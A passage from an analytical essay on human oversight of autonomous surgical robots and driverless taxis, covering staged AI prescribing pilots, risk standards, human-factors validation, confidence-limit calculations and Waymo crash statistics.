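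The second flaw would arise if a regulator doubted how well a robot recognises tissue but approved it because a surgeon would be watching. Green's remedy for a system that needs frequent overrides is to improve it or stop using it. Herrmann similarly argues, from an engineering perspective, that a system needs changing or replacing if people have to intervene routinely.

Green proposes keeping human oversight but testing it before an agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and run experiments showing that people can oversee it, first with members of the public and then with the professionals who would do the job. The public or an elected body would then review the agency's report and decide whether to approve the system.

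There are good reasons to question the first flaw. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. A judge may wait years to learn whether a prediction was right, and never learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A surgeon, by contrast, sees at once that a robot has cut in the wrong place. Sterz and colleagues also cite studies in which operators identified automated errors, and Green acknowledges one evaluation in which child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes.

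The second flaw is also less serious where the law demands other safeguards. The experts who advised the European Commission treated oversight as one protection among several and thought more intensive testing could make up for weaker oversight. Medical device law requires evidence of safety, and the UN vehicle rules require a safety case.

But these safeguards are not always strong. Most of the surgical robots that Lee and colleagues identified had no clinical test data in their FDA files. Green's demand for evidence that people can supervise therefore seems reasonable for robots too. The FDA recommends user tests that come close to meeting this demand for critical tasks, but it does not require them.

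### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the system and the people who designed and managed it. The title refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on a misleading reading, concluded that there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but managers had ignored recurring faults in the plant's filters and told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

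The legal response to the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe was similar. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis to charge the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The court did not have to decide who designed a car that alerted its operator only about 0.2 seconds before impact, or who cut the number of operators from two to one.

However, the operator in Tempe was partly to blame, because an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The four conditions of Sterz and colleagues help to divide the responsibility. Until the last couple of seconds, the operator had a brake pedal, a view of the road and the ability to look up. The company had the power to add a second operator and could have learned from its cameras that operators were distracted. On this account both were responsible, and neither's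 blame reduces the other's.

Legislators can also decide in advance who is responsible. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act makes an authorised company, not the person in the driving seat, answerable for how the car drives itself. This largely protects that person from being blamed for the system's failures while it is driving, although they could still be blamed if they take over late.

Surgery has no equivalent rule. Intuitive argues that the surgeon is fully responsible unless there is a technical failure. This is plausible for the da Vinci, which only copies the surgeon's movements, but it would be much less fair for a robot that chose its own cuts and gave the surgeon less than a second to object. However, shifting all the blame to the manufacturer could make some supervisors less careful, so the surgeon should probably remain responsible for the plans they have time to review.

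### Withdrawing oversight in stages

Regulators can start with close supervision and loosen it as evidence accumulates. Utah began testing this approach in October 2026 with software that prescribes acne treatments. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review for the company, Nolla Health:

1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
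2. A physician reviews each decision afterwards, up to the 500th patient.
3. A physician checks a weekly sample.

The software can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, so it has fixed limits at every stage. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's 12-month agreement with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), relaxes particular rules for it but states that this is not an endorsement.

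In an earlier Utah pilot, Doctronic has used AI to renew existing prescriptions since January 2026. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10%, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter objecting to the pilot and to how late they had learned of it. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that they recommended suspending it. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) defended such pilots as controlled tests of safety.

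The consumer group Public Citizen criticises staged designs for making human review occasional instead of continuous. It also argues that renewals often require judgement, for example about side effects or whether a patient's condition has changed.

The numbers of patients in the early stages give only modest reassurance. If physicians find no errors in 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as 3% (the upper 95% confidence limit), assuming they notice every error. If they catch only 60% of errors, the limit is about 5%. After 500 prescriptions without a detected error, the corresponding limits are 0.6% and 1%. Sampling is even less effective for finding individual errors. If physicians review 10% of prescriptions and catch 60% of the errors in them, they would find about one in every 17 errors overall.

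These limits may be acceptable for an acne cream, because a physician who finds a mistake a week later can usually tell the patient to stop using it, but a later review cannot restore tissue that a surgical robot has removed. A hospital that wanted to loosen supervision of such a robot gradually could start with camera movements, which the surgeon can easily reverse, and keep requiring approval for each cut until the final stage.

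## How a manufacturer turns the requirements into tests

A hospital needs to know how well its supervision of a robot works before it reduces that supervision. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to stop a high-risk robot, but a test engineer also needs to know how quickly and reliably the robot must stop, and in what conditions. The harmonised EU standards that should supply these details are late, so manufacturers rely mainly on older standards for medical devices and vehicles. These explain how to find hazards and test safeguards, but manufacturers must set most of the numerical limits themselves.

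The examples below apply one requirement, that a supervisor can stop the robot before it does harm, to a robot that mills bone and then to a driverless taxi. The speeds, distances and risk limits are illustrative.

### From a hazard to a time limit

ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), usually called ISO 14971, sets out how manufacturers manage risk by identifying hazards, estimating and evaluating the risks, controlling them, and monitoring whether the controls work. The standard distinguishes a hazard (a potential source of harm) from a hazardous situation (in which people are exposed to the hazard) and from the harm itself. When a robot mills bone for a knee replacement, the spinning cutter is a hazard. A hazardous situation arises if someone knocks a tracking marker and the robot starts milling towards the artery behind the knee, and the harm would be a severed artery.

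The manufacturer estimates each risk from the severity of the harm and its probability, then compares it with criteria in its own risk management plan, according to a summary by Trevino. The probability of harm has two parts:

P(harm) = P<sub>1</sub> × P<sub>2</sub>

P<sub>1</sub> is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P<sub>2</sub> is the probability that it then leads to harm. Suppose a marker shifts unnoticed in one operation in 2,000, and the manufacturer's plan tolerates one severed artery in 100,000 operations. P<sub>2</sub> can be at most 2%. If the surgeon is the only safeguard, the surgeon must stop the cutter in at least 49 of every 50 such cases.

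The manufacturer also needs a time limit. If the artery is 5 mm beyond the planned region and the cutter advances at 2 mm/s, it will arrive in 2.5 seconds. A measurable version of the requirement might be:

- The surgeon presses the stop pedal within 2.0 seconds of the cutter leaving the planned region.
- The cutter comes to rest within 0.2 seconds of the press.

The cutter would then travel at most 4.4 mm. The surgeon has to notice the problem from the wound itself, because the screen still shows the cutter in the right place.

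### Testing the robot and the surgeon

IEC 80601-2-77, the product standard for surgical robots (IEC, *Medical electrical equipment*, 2019), defines a protective stop as one that halts motion to control a risk but leaves the system able to resume. A person or the software can trigger it. The standard also requires that no unacceptable risk result if the robot's control of an instrument deteriorates or the surgeon loses essential information, such as the camera image. An annex gives equations for stopping performance and minimum distances, but only as guidance.

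Engineers can test the stopping time on a bench, with the arm in different positions and under different loads. They can repeat the test thousands of times at little cost.

Testing whether surgeons can work the controls safely is harder. For this, IEC 80601-2-77 refers manufacturers to IEC 62366-1, the usability standard for medical devices. The committee for IEC 80601-2-77 agreed that robotic surgical equipment only assists a surgeon, who keeps some control or supervision. Regulators had objected to the word "robot" because it implied that the machine performed the operation.

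Under IEC 62366-1, the manufacturer describes the intended users and setting, lists the errors those users might make, and selects the situations in which an error could cause harm. It improves the design through small trials, called formative evaluations, then tests the finished design in a summative evaluation, which the FDA calls human factors validation.

A test of the milling robot could have surgeons operate on artificial knees while a researcher shifts a marker without warning. The FDA recommends defining success in advance and including rare but dangerous situations. Because people forget their training, it also recommends waiting between an hour and several days after training before the test. Manufacturers should normally time a task only if speed matters clinically, as it does with the milling robot. Interviewers then ask participants about any errors, including any they did not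 notice.

Suppose two surgeons press the pedal too late because a surgical drape has covered it. The FDA expects the manufacturer to provide evidence that its remedy works, so a promise of better training or a clearer manual is not enough.

### The line in the approval file

The manufacturer records the result in a table called a use-related risk analysis. Fiala and Maiorana (2026), in *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*, an FDA presentation, show the recommended columns. The entry for the stop pedal might look like this:

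| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| User task | Stop the cutter when it leaves the planned region |
| Possible use error | The surgeon does not notice, or presses the pedal too late |
| Hazardous situation | The cutter advances towards the artery |
| Potential harm and severity | Severed artery; life-threatening |
| Critical task | Yes |
| Risk controls | Speed limit of 2 mm/s; pedal that a drape cannot cover; stop within 0.2 seconds |
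| Validation method | Simulated operation with an unannounced marker shift; bench test of the stop |

A reviewer should be able to trace this entry to the final test results. Under guidance from May 2026, submissions to the FDA fall into three categories, which determine how much of the evidence the manufacturer sends. A new robot with a complex interface and critical tasks would probably need the fullest submission, which includes the table and a report on the validation test.

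### What a test with 15 participants can prove

The FDA revised its guidance in August 2026. The consultancy Research Collective lists three changes, none of which affects the recommended minimum of 15 participants from each user group.

Suppose all 15 surgeons stop the cutter in time. If each had the same independent probability p of failing, the probability of seeing no failures in n trials would be (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The upper 95% confidence limit is the value of p at which a perfect result would occur only 5% of the time:

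(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

For 15 surgeons, p is about 18%. For the eight successful trials of SRT-H, the gallbladder robot, it is about 31%.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate that is still possible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 149 | 2% |
| 299 | 1% |

The failure rate for the milling robot must be no more than 2%. To show this, 149 surgeons would have to be tested without a failure. If the true rate were 18%, the robot would sever an artery in about one operation in 11,000, nine times the manufacturer's limit. If one of the 15 surgeons failed, the true rate could be as high as 28%.

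Repeating the test ten times with each of the 15 surgeons would not solve the problem, because the 150 trials would not be independent and the surgeons would expect another marker shift after the first.

The FDA's guidance describes the validation test as mainly qualitative, meant to find and fix faults in the design rather than to prove a failure rate. To support testing with 15 participants, it cites a 2003 study by Faulkner in which 60 people used a piece of software. Random groups of 15 found 97% of the known problems on average, and never less than 90%. Groups of five sometimes found only 55%.

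The test is therefore good at finding common problems. A design fault that affects one surgeon in ten has a 79% chance of appearing at least once among 15 participants. For a fault that affects one in 50, the chance is only 26%.

Making the robot less dependent on the surgeon may be better than recruiting 149 surgeons. ISO 14971 gives safer design and protective measures priority over warnings and training. Suppose the manufacturer adds a second marker that detects 95% of shifts and stops the robot automatically. The surgeon would then have to handle one shift in 40,000 operations, and could fail in 40% of those cases without exceeding the limit. Testing 15 surgeons with no failures would be enough to show this, and 59 bench tests without a miss would support the 95% figure. However, surgeons might watch less carefully if they expect the robot to stop itself, so the manufacturer should test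 them with the automatic stop installed.

### The same requirement for a driverless taxi

A remote assistant can usually prevent harm only after the car asks for help. Suppose firefighters have laid a hose across the street, and a taxi travelling at 36 km/h detects it 120 metres ahead but cannot identify it. Gentle braking at 2 m/s² takes 25 metres, and the manufacturer wants the car to stop 5 metres short of the hose. The car can therefore travel for 90 metres, or nine seconds, before it must brake.

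An assistant may take longer than nine seconds to answer, especially during a surge in requests. The manufacturer would do better to change the requirement so that the car brakes after nine seconds unless an assistant has told it to continue.

This still fails if the software does not detect the hose. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards like this, where nothing is broken but the system's abilities are inadequate for the situation. ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as a wet hose on dark asphalt at night. They test the hazardous situations they know about and use simulation and road driving to search for unknown ones.

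ISO 21448 also has the manufacturer set an acceptance criterion and a validation target, which is the amount of testing needed to show that the system meets the criterion. Suppose the criterion is no more than one entry into a closed street per million kilometres. If such events happen at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T kilometres is e<sup>−λT</sup>. Setting this to 0.05, for 95% confidence, gives T ≈ 3/λ, so the cars would have to drive about three million kilometres without entering a closed street.

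UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, describes how to assemble the evidence into a safety case, which the new UN vehicle rules also require. It calls for independent assessment but sets no pass mark for driving. For the taxi, the top claim might be that it does not enter a closed street without permission. The supporting claims could be:

| Claim | Test | Acceptance limit |
|---|---|---|
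| The car detects a closed street from 120 metres | Staged closures and altered recordings, including rain and darkness | No misses in 3,000 varied approaches |
| If no answer arrives, it stops at least 5 metres short | Track tests with a delayed or blocked connection | No failures in 300 runs |
| It starts braking within 0.5 seconds of receiving an order to stop | Track tests with synchronised clocks | No failures in 300 runs |
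| Assistants answer 99% of requests within nine seconds | Exercise with ten times the usual number of requests | 99% or more |

The safety case needs the staffing claim even though the taxi can stop safely without an answer. Many taxis stopped across a city can hold up ambulances, as San Francisco's power cut showed, so the safety case has to treat a long wait for an answer as a hazard too.

### What a test of explainability would measure

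A manufacturer could use the same approach to test an explanation, but would first have to decide what counts as success. Researchers have proposed three main measures:

| Measure | Question for the surgeon | How a poor explanation could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Why did the robot pause? | The surgeon repeats a false reason from the screen |
| Prediction | What will the robot do next? | The surgeon has learned the robot's habits without knowing the reasons for them |
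| Correct overrides | Would you approve this plan? | The surgeon sees the error on the scan and ignores the explanation |

Comprehension is the easiest requirement to test. The FDA already recommends open-ended, neutrally worded questions to test knowledge that observers cannot judge from behaviour, such as whether a user understands a warning. Manufacturers could use the same method to test whether users understand a robot's explanations.

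Prediction is more demanding because the surgeon has to apply the explanation to a new situation. Predicting the next movement would be especially useful with a robot that moves continuously, since a surgeon who knows what should happen next can notice sooner when the robot does something else.

Of the three measures, correct overrides relate most closely to safety. The manufacturer would count how many faulty and good plans surgeons reject, with and without explanations. If explanations raised the proportion of faulty plans rejected from 60% to 80%, and each surgeon judged one faulty plan, the test would need about 80 surgeons in each group, far more than the usual 15, to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

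Correct overrides are probably the best main measure, and comprehension questions can help find out why an explanation failed. None of the three measures shows that an explanation is faithful, so engineers should test that separately.

### Monitoring and updates

Monitoring after release can provide evidence that a small test cannot. If surgeons use the milling robot in 100,000 operations a year, about 50 marker shifts will occur. The robot's logs could show how quickly someone stopped the cutter each time. After three years without a failure, the manufacturer would have about 150 real cases, enough to support the 2% limit. But patients would have borne the risk in the meantime, and the logs would have to record shifts that the robot did not detect.

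UL 4600 calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds. For the taxi, one indicator could be the percentage of requests that assistants answer within nine seconds. If it fell below 99%, the company would have to revisit its safety case even if nobody had been hurt.

Updates to learned software complicate testing because evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one. Engineers can replay recorded situations through the new version and check whether it makes worse decisions than the old one. But a recording cannot show how a cyclist would have reacted if the car had moved differently, so engineers also need simulation and track tests.

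A fleet of 3,000 taxis, each driving 200 km a day, would take five days to repeat the three million kilometres. A company with 50 taxis would need 300 days, and would probably have updated the software again by then. The larger company gathers evidence faster, but it also exposes far more people to a new fault on the first day.

Under the FDA's 2026 guidance, a manufacturer needs little new evidence about users when it changes only the algorithm. Fiala and Maiorana give the example of software that detects lesions in the gut. If the manufacturer improves the algorithm but leaves the interface, users, uses, setting, training and labelling unchanged, it can submit a short justification without new user tests. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance* that even when a change affects critical tasks, the manufacturer may be able to replace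 new tests with a rationale and objective evidence that the existing risk controls still work.

This could miss a problem with robots. Suppose a learned policy controls the cutter, and under the old version the cutter usually pauses for a second before it goes off course. Surgeons learn to treat the pause as a warning. A retrained version makes fewer mistakes but no longer pauses before the ones that remain. The screen and pedal are the same, yet the surgeon has a second less to react.

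There are two partial safeguards. Fiala confirmed that the categories determine only what a manufacturer submits, not what testing it should do. According to Research Collective, the revised guidance from August 2026 also lists "device logic" as an example of the user interface, so a reviewer could argue that a change in how the robot moves is a change to the interface. Manufacturers would be safer repeating the stopping test whenever an update changes how the robot moves or fails, even when the update falls under a change plan that the FDA has already authorised.

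### Requirements without an agreed measure

*Assessing High-Risk Systems* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) matches the AI Act's requirements to methods for verifying them. It separates controls, such as documents and procedures, from tests, which examine how a system behaves. All seven of its methods for human agency and oversight are controls. One is to confirm that a person can take over at any time, but the framework sets no time limit or success rate.

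They list two tests of explainability. An assessor checks that the system provides understandable explanations using a recognised technique, and that heat maps highlight relevant parts of the input. Neither test requires measuring whether users understand the explanation or make better decisions with it.

Buscemi and colleagues apply the framework to software that detects cyberattacks on cars. For manual override, they point out that engineers can overrule the software's decisions and correct its labels during development. This is useful, but it does not show that anyone could intervene while the car is on the road. They present the framework as a starting point and deliberately leave out sector standards such as ISO 14971 and ISO 26262, which would help manufacturers set limits for a particular machine.

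More criteria would not necessarily fill the gap. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) uses an AI-assisted process to assess 324 general-purpose robot models against 149 criteria for industrial readiness. Even the best model met only a fraction of them. Such a list can show which features are missing, but a regulator still has to decide how well each feature must work.

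| Property | What a manufacturer can measure | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the machine | Time and distance to a safe state | A general limit for surgical robots |
| A person's ability to stop it | Success rate and reaction time | An agreed maximum failure rate |
| Faithful explanation | Change in behaviour when the supposed cause changes | A standard test procedure |
| Useful explanation | Comprehension, prediction and correct overrides | Agreement on which to use, and a pass mark |
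| Effective oversight | Errors caught and correct actions wrongly overridden | Limits for both |
| Sustained attention | Errors caught late in a shift or after months of use | A standard long-term test |

Sustained attention is especially hard to test before approval, because a one-hour session cannot show how a remote assistant will perform at the end of a 12-hour shift. Companies could measure it during normal work by occasionally inserting a recorded request with a known answer. Airport security similarly adds images of fake weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. A taxi company would have to ensure that these tests never delayed an answer to a real car.

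## Whether a good safety record can replace explanation and human control

A manufacturer whose robots have worked for years and hurt few people may ask why it should also have to test explanations and stop controls, especially when nobody has agreed on a pass mark. Its case, the argument from outcomes, has four premises:

1. Explanation and human control matter only because they prevent harm.
2. The robot harms fewer people than the humans who would otherwise do the work.
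3. It will continue to do so wherever people use it, including after software updates.
4. Requiring explanations or human takeover would make the robot less safe or delay its use.

If all four are true, a regulator should ask for the safety record and leave the rest to the manufacturer. The claim that human control could do harm is plausible, because the supervisor of a very reliable machine can introduce more errors than they correct.

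### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Medicine has long accepted something like this argument. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and it is still unclear why lithium steadies patients' moods. Doctors have also acted on convincing theories that proved wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic breast operations because they believed that removing more tissue would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that it did not.

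Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) apply similar reasoning to medical AI in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. They argue that current methods are unlikely to explain decisions about individual patients reliably. They prefer thorough validation on both the developer's own data and outside data, and caution against requiring explainability. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi also worries that people trust explainable models more even when those models are less accurate.

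Some authors go further and suggest that favouring readable models over accurate ones may be a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) argues that a preference for accurate but opaque systems could be lethal too, because patients benefit from a system only if doctors interpret its output well. This argument is strong for software that advises a doctor, but weaker for a robot that acts on its own decisions.

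The comparison with drugs is a much stronger argument for giving up explanation than for giving up human control. A doctor who cannot explain how lithium works can still measure its level in the patient's blood and stop the treatment. A drug also stays the same after its trial, whereas a robot's maker may change its software every few weeks.

### Waymo's crash record

Driverless taxis provide the best test of whether a robot harms fewer people than humans do. The newest figures are from Waymo itself and cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. The benchmark is the number of crashes that average human drivers would have had over the same distance, which Waymo's researchers calculate from police reports and adjust for the parts of each city where the taxis drive most.

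| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |

(The counts follow from the company's published percentages and differences. The intervals are calculated from those counts and treat the benchmark as exact.)

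On these figures, human drivers would have about 310 more injury crashes than Waymo in every 100 million miles, so a rule that delayed the taxis for that distance would lead to more people being hurt.

The intervals reflect only chance, and the choice of benchmark may matter more. Waymo assumes that a third of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the injury benchmark accordingly. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The benchmark also varies far more between cities than the taxis' results do. Waymo's injury rate is 0.67 crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles, but the human benchmarks are 6.71 and 2.49. The difference between the 90% reduction in San Francisco and the 65% reduction in Los Angeles therefore comes mostly from the benchmarks.

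Waymo employees also wrote much of the peer-reviewed research behind the method. The latest of these papers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. The largest reduction it reports is in collisions between vehicles at junctions, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has made its own comparison of Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies had filed with the federal regulator and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas. With so few crashes, the reduction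 could be roughly 59% to 75% after allowing for chance alone. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco and a rate 4% higher than that of human drivers in Austin, where there was little data.

Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. The criticism is fair, and the IIHS researchers largely share it. They had to use a great deal of judgement to decide which crashes were probably or possibly reportable, and they kept only 22%. They call this method unsustainable as fleets grow. They also relied on mileage data that Waymo publishes voluntarily and its competitors do not publish.

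Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports. The insurer Swiss Re led a study with Waymo covering 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study found 92% fewer injury claims for the autonomous vehicles than for all human drivers, and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent cars. Better safety equipment in newer vehicles therefore explains little of the difference.

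Together, these studies make it very likely that Waymo's taxis injure fewer people per mile than average drivers do on the same city streets. However, that average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or texting. The new UN rules require an automated vehicle to match a "competent and careful" driver, and Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

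Crash rates also leave out some kinds of harm. During San Francisco's power cut, a stopped Waymo car held up an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late. Even if the patient's condition had worsened, the delay would not have appeared in any of these figures.

### How many miles without a death

Deaths are too rare for Waymo to compare with human drivers yet. The current official rate is 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, from NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, which covers the first half of 2026. To be 95% confident that its taxis are no worse than human drivers, a company must drive about 3/λ miles without a death, where λ is the human rate per mile:

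T = −ln(0.05) / λ = 2.996 / (1.02 × 10<sup>−8</sup>) ≈ 294 million miles

Each death raises the distance required:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate no worse than the human one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 294 million |
| 1 | 465 million |
| 2 | 617 million |

The answer depends on which human fatality rate is used. Quarterly figures in NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* suggest that the rate tends to be lower early in the year. With the full-year 2025 rate of 1.10, the distance falls to 272 million miles, almost exactly what Waymo had driven by June 2026.

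Waymo may still not have passed the test, because its published results combine deaths with serious injuries, and its three crashes in that category may include deaths. The national rate also covers rural roads and motorways, which are very different from the streets where Waymo drives. It counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved, while Waymo counts every crash that involves one of its cars. If fatal crashes involved 1.5 vehicles per death, the comparable human rate would be about 1.5 per 100 million miles, and 196 million miles without a death would be enough to pass the test.

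A safe taxi could easily fail this test. If its true death rate were half the human rate, it would have only a 22% chance of driving 294 million miles without a death. The test would also take smaller companies too long. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026 and at that rate could cover the distance in a year and a half, but a company with 50 taxis, each driving 200 km a day, would need 130 years.

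The calculation also assumes that deaths occur independently. Human drivers rarely all make the same mistake on the same day, but thousands of taxis share the same software, so a faulty update or a successful cyberattack could cause many crashes at once. Millions of uneventful miles provide little evidence about a disaster that might happen once in 20 years.

### New conditions and new software

The argument from outcomes also assumes that a good safety record will continue, even in conditions it doesn't yet cover. Waymo's results come from cities with hardly any snow, and its benchmark excludes motorways. Despite its good record on city streets, the company recalled its whole fleet in November 2026, partly because cars had entered closed motorway lanes, and paused motorway driving.

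Insurers have a standard way to decide how much weight an old record deserves, called credibility weighting. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* applies it to driverless cars whose operating conditions change. In its simplest form, the estimated crash rate is

Z × (rate in the new conditions) + (1 − Z) × (rate elsewhere)

where Z rises from 0 towards 1 as the cars gather experience in the new conditions. Suppose a taxi with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles elsewhere has three in its first million miles in a snowy city. If Z is 0.2, the estimate is about 1.1. An insurer can charge more while Z is low, but a regulator has to decide whether the taxis should be there at all.

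Software updates raise the same problem in cities where the taxis already operate. Waymo combines all its software versions in one record because splitting the miles by version would make the results less certain. It uses a separate safety case to decide whether each new version is ready. This is reasonable, but it means the record mainly gives reason to trust the company's testing, so it cannot replace that testing.

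Less serious crashes can reveal a bad update quickly. At its 2026 pace, Waymo would expect about 11 injury crashes a month. If an update tripled that number, the company would probably notice within weeks, whereas a threefold increase in deaths could go unnoticed for years.

### Models that people can read from the start

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, disputes the idea that explanation makes systems less safe. Rudin agrees with Ghassemi and colleagues that explanations added to an opaque model are unreliable, but draws the opposite conclusion, that developers should build readable models from the start. A readable model is its own explanation, so the explanation always matches what the model does. A separate explanation that matches the model's decisions 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user cannot tell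 which.

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for data with meaningful categories, such as age or number of past crimes. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. The team could read the models, which helped them find errors in the data and false assumptions. Correcting these improved accuracy much more than switching algorithms did.

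This evidence is less convincing for robots. A camera image consists of millions of brightness values, and no single value identifies a cyclist. Rudin accepts that neural networks have brought major gains in computer vision, and argues that developers can make them partly interpretable without losing accuracy. However, none of the paper's main examples is a machine that must act within a fraction of a second.

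A robot could combine the two kinds of model. In a suturing robot, a neural network could measure the thickness of the tissue and the width of the gap, and a short list of rules could then set the depth and spacing of the stitches. A surgeon could check the rules before the operation, although a wrong measurement would still produce a bad stitch. If such a robot performed as well as an opaque one, the opaque robot's maker could no longer argue that requiring explanations would lead to more deaths. Before accepting an opaque design, regulators could therefore ask its maker to compare it with a combined one.

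### Reasons owed to people, and causes of harm

Some critics argue that explanations matter for reasons beyond preventing harm. A patient may want to know why a robot's plan removes more tissue than expected, even if such plans usually turn out well, because the patient has to consent and live with the result. In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, Ploug and Holm (2025) argue that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests. So patients may be entitled to reasons that today's methods cannot supply. Babic and Cohen, in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, argue that explainability should not be a moral or legal requirement unless it meets certain conditions, which current approaches often fail to meet.

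A passenger's claim to an explanation seems weaker, because a taxi ride is brief and easy to refuse. A cyclist hit by the taxi never agreed to share the road with it, and so has a stronger claim. The cyclist cannot learn from a low average crash rate what went wrong or who should pay.

Engineers also need to know what caused a failure. In 2023, a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian after its software mistook the collision for a side impact. Engineers could not have learned this from the company's overall crash rate, and they could not have corrected the fault without knowing it. But this need justifies logs, recordings and replays more than explanations during the journey, and a maker could meet it without ever giving passengers a reason.

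A good safety record may be a better substitute for explanation than for human control. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, argue that clinical validation alone cannot prevent people from losing control of AI. The review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explainability. On that view, an opaque model could be acceptable for advising a surgeon even if it should not perform surgery autonomously.

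### Why surgery has no comparable record

No surgical robot has a safety record like Waymo's, mainly because surgeons still control or closely supervise the robots that operate on people. A good result therefore reflects the surgeon's skill as well as the robot's performance. Experiments with more independent robots have involved only a few animals or organs.

The FDA's reports on existing robots are little help in judging how safe those robots are, because they leave out the operations that went well. Most taxi companies similarly report their crashes but not their mileage.

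Harm from surgery is also harder to recognise than a crash. A join in the bowel may leak days after the operation, and the cause could be a bad stitch, poor blood supply or the patient's illness. Surgeons may choose healthier patients for the robot, which would make it look safer than it is.

In surgery, researchers can assign patients to a robot or a surgeon at random. Suppose leaks follow 5% of operations by surgeons and 2.5% of those by a robot. A trial with about 900 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would be better evidence than Waymo's comparison, because the two groups would differ only by chance before surgery. But it would be too small to rule out rare disasters. To be 95% confident that a fatal robot error occurs in fewer than one operation in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 operations without such an error.

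### A taxi without a steering wheel

Zoox's robotaxi, which has a federal exemption to operate without manual controls, is a useful test of whether a good safety record can replace explanation and human control. There is a strong case for leaving out the steering wheel. A passenger might be drunk or 12 years old, one who was reading would need several seconds to take over, and grabbing the wheel at the wrong moment could cause a crash.

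However, the public record that would justify trusting Zoox's taxi is missing. IIHS counted ten crashes involving Zoox vehicles that were probably serious enough to report to the police, but it could not calculate a crash rate because the company does not publish its driverless mileage. Waymo's results cannot substitute for this record because Zoox uses different software and a different vehicle.

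People outside the taxi would also lose some control over it. Firefighters could not drive it out of the way, as they can a Waymo car, and Zoox's remote staff do not drive its vehicles. If the software fails to move the taxi, someone has to push or tow it. A good crash record could justify removing the passenger's controls, but a regulator should still require a quick way for emergency crews to move the vehicle.

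### A robot that sutures better than most surgeons

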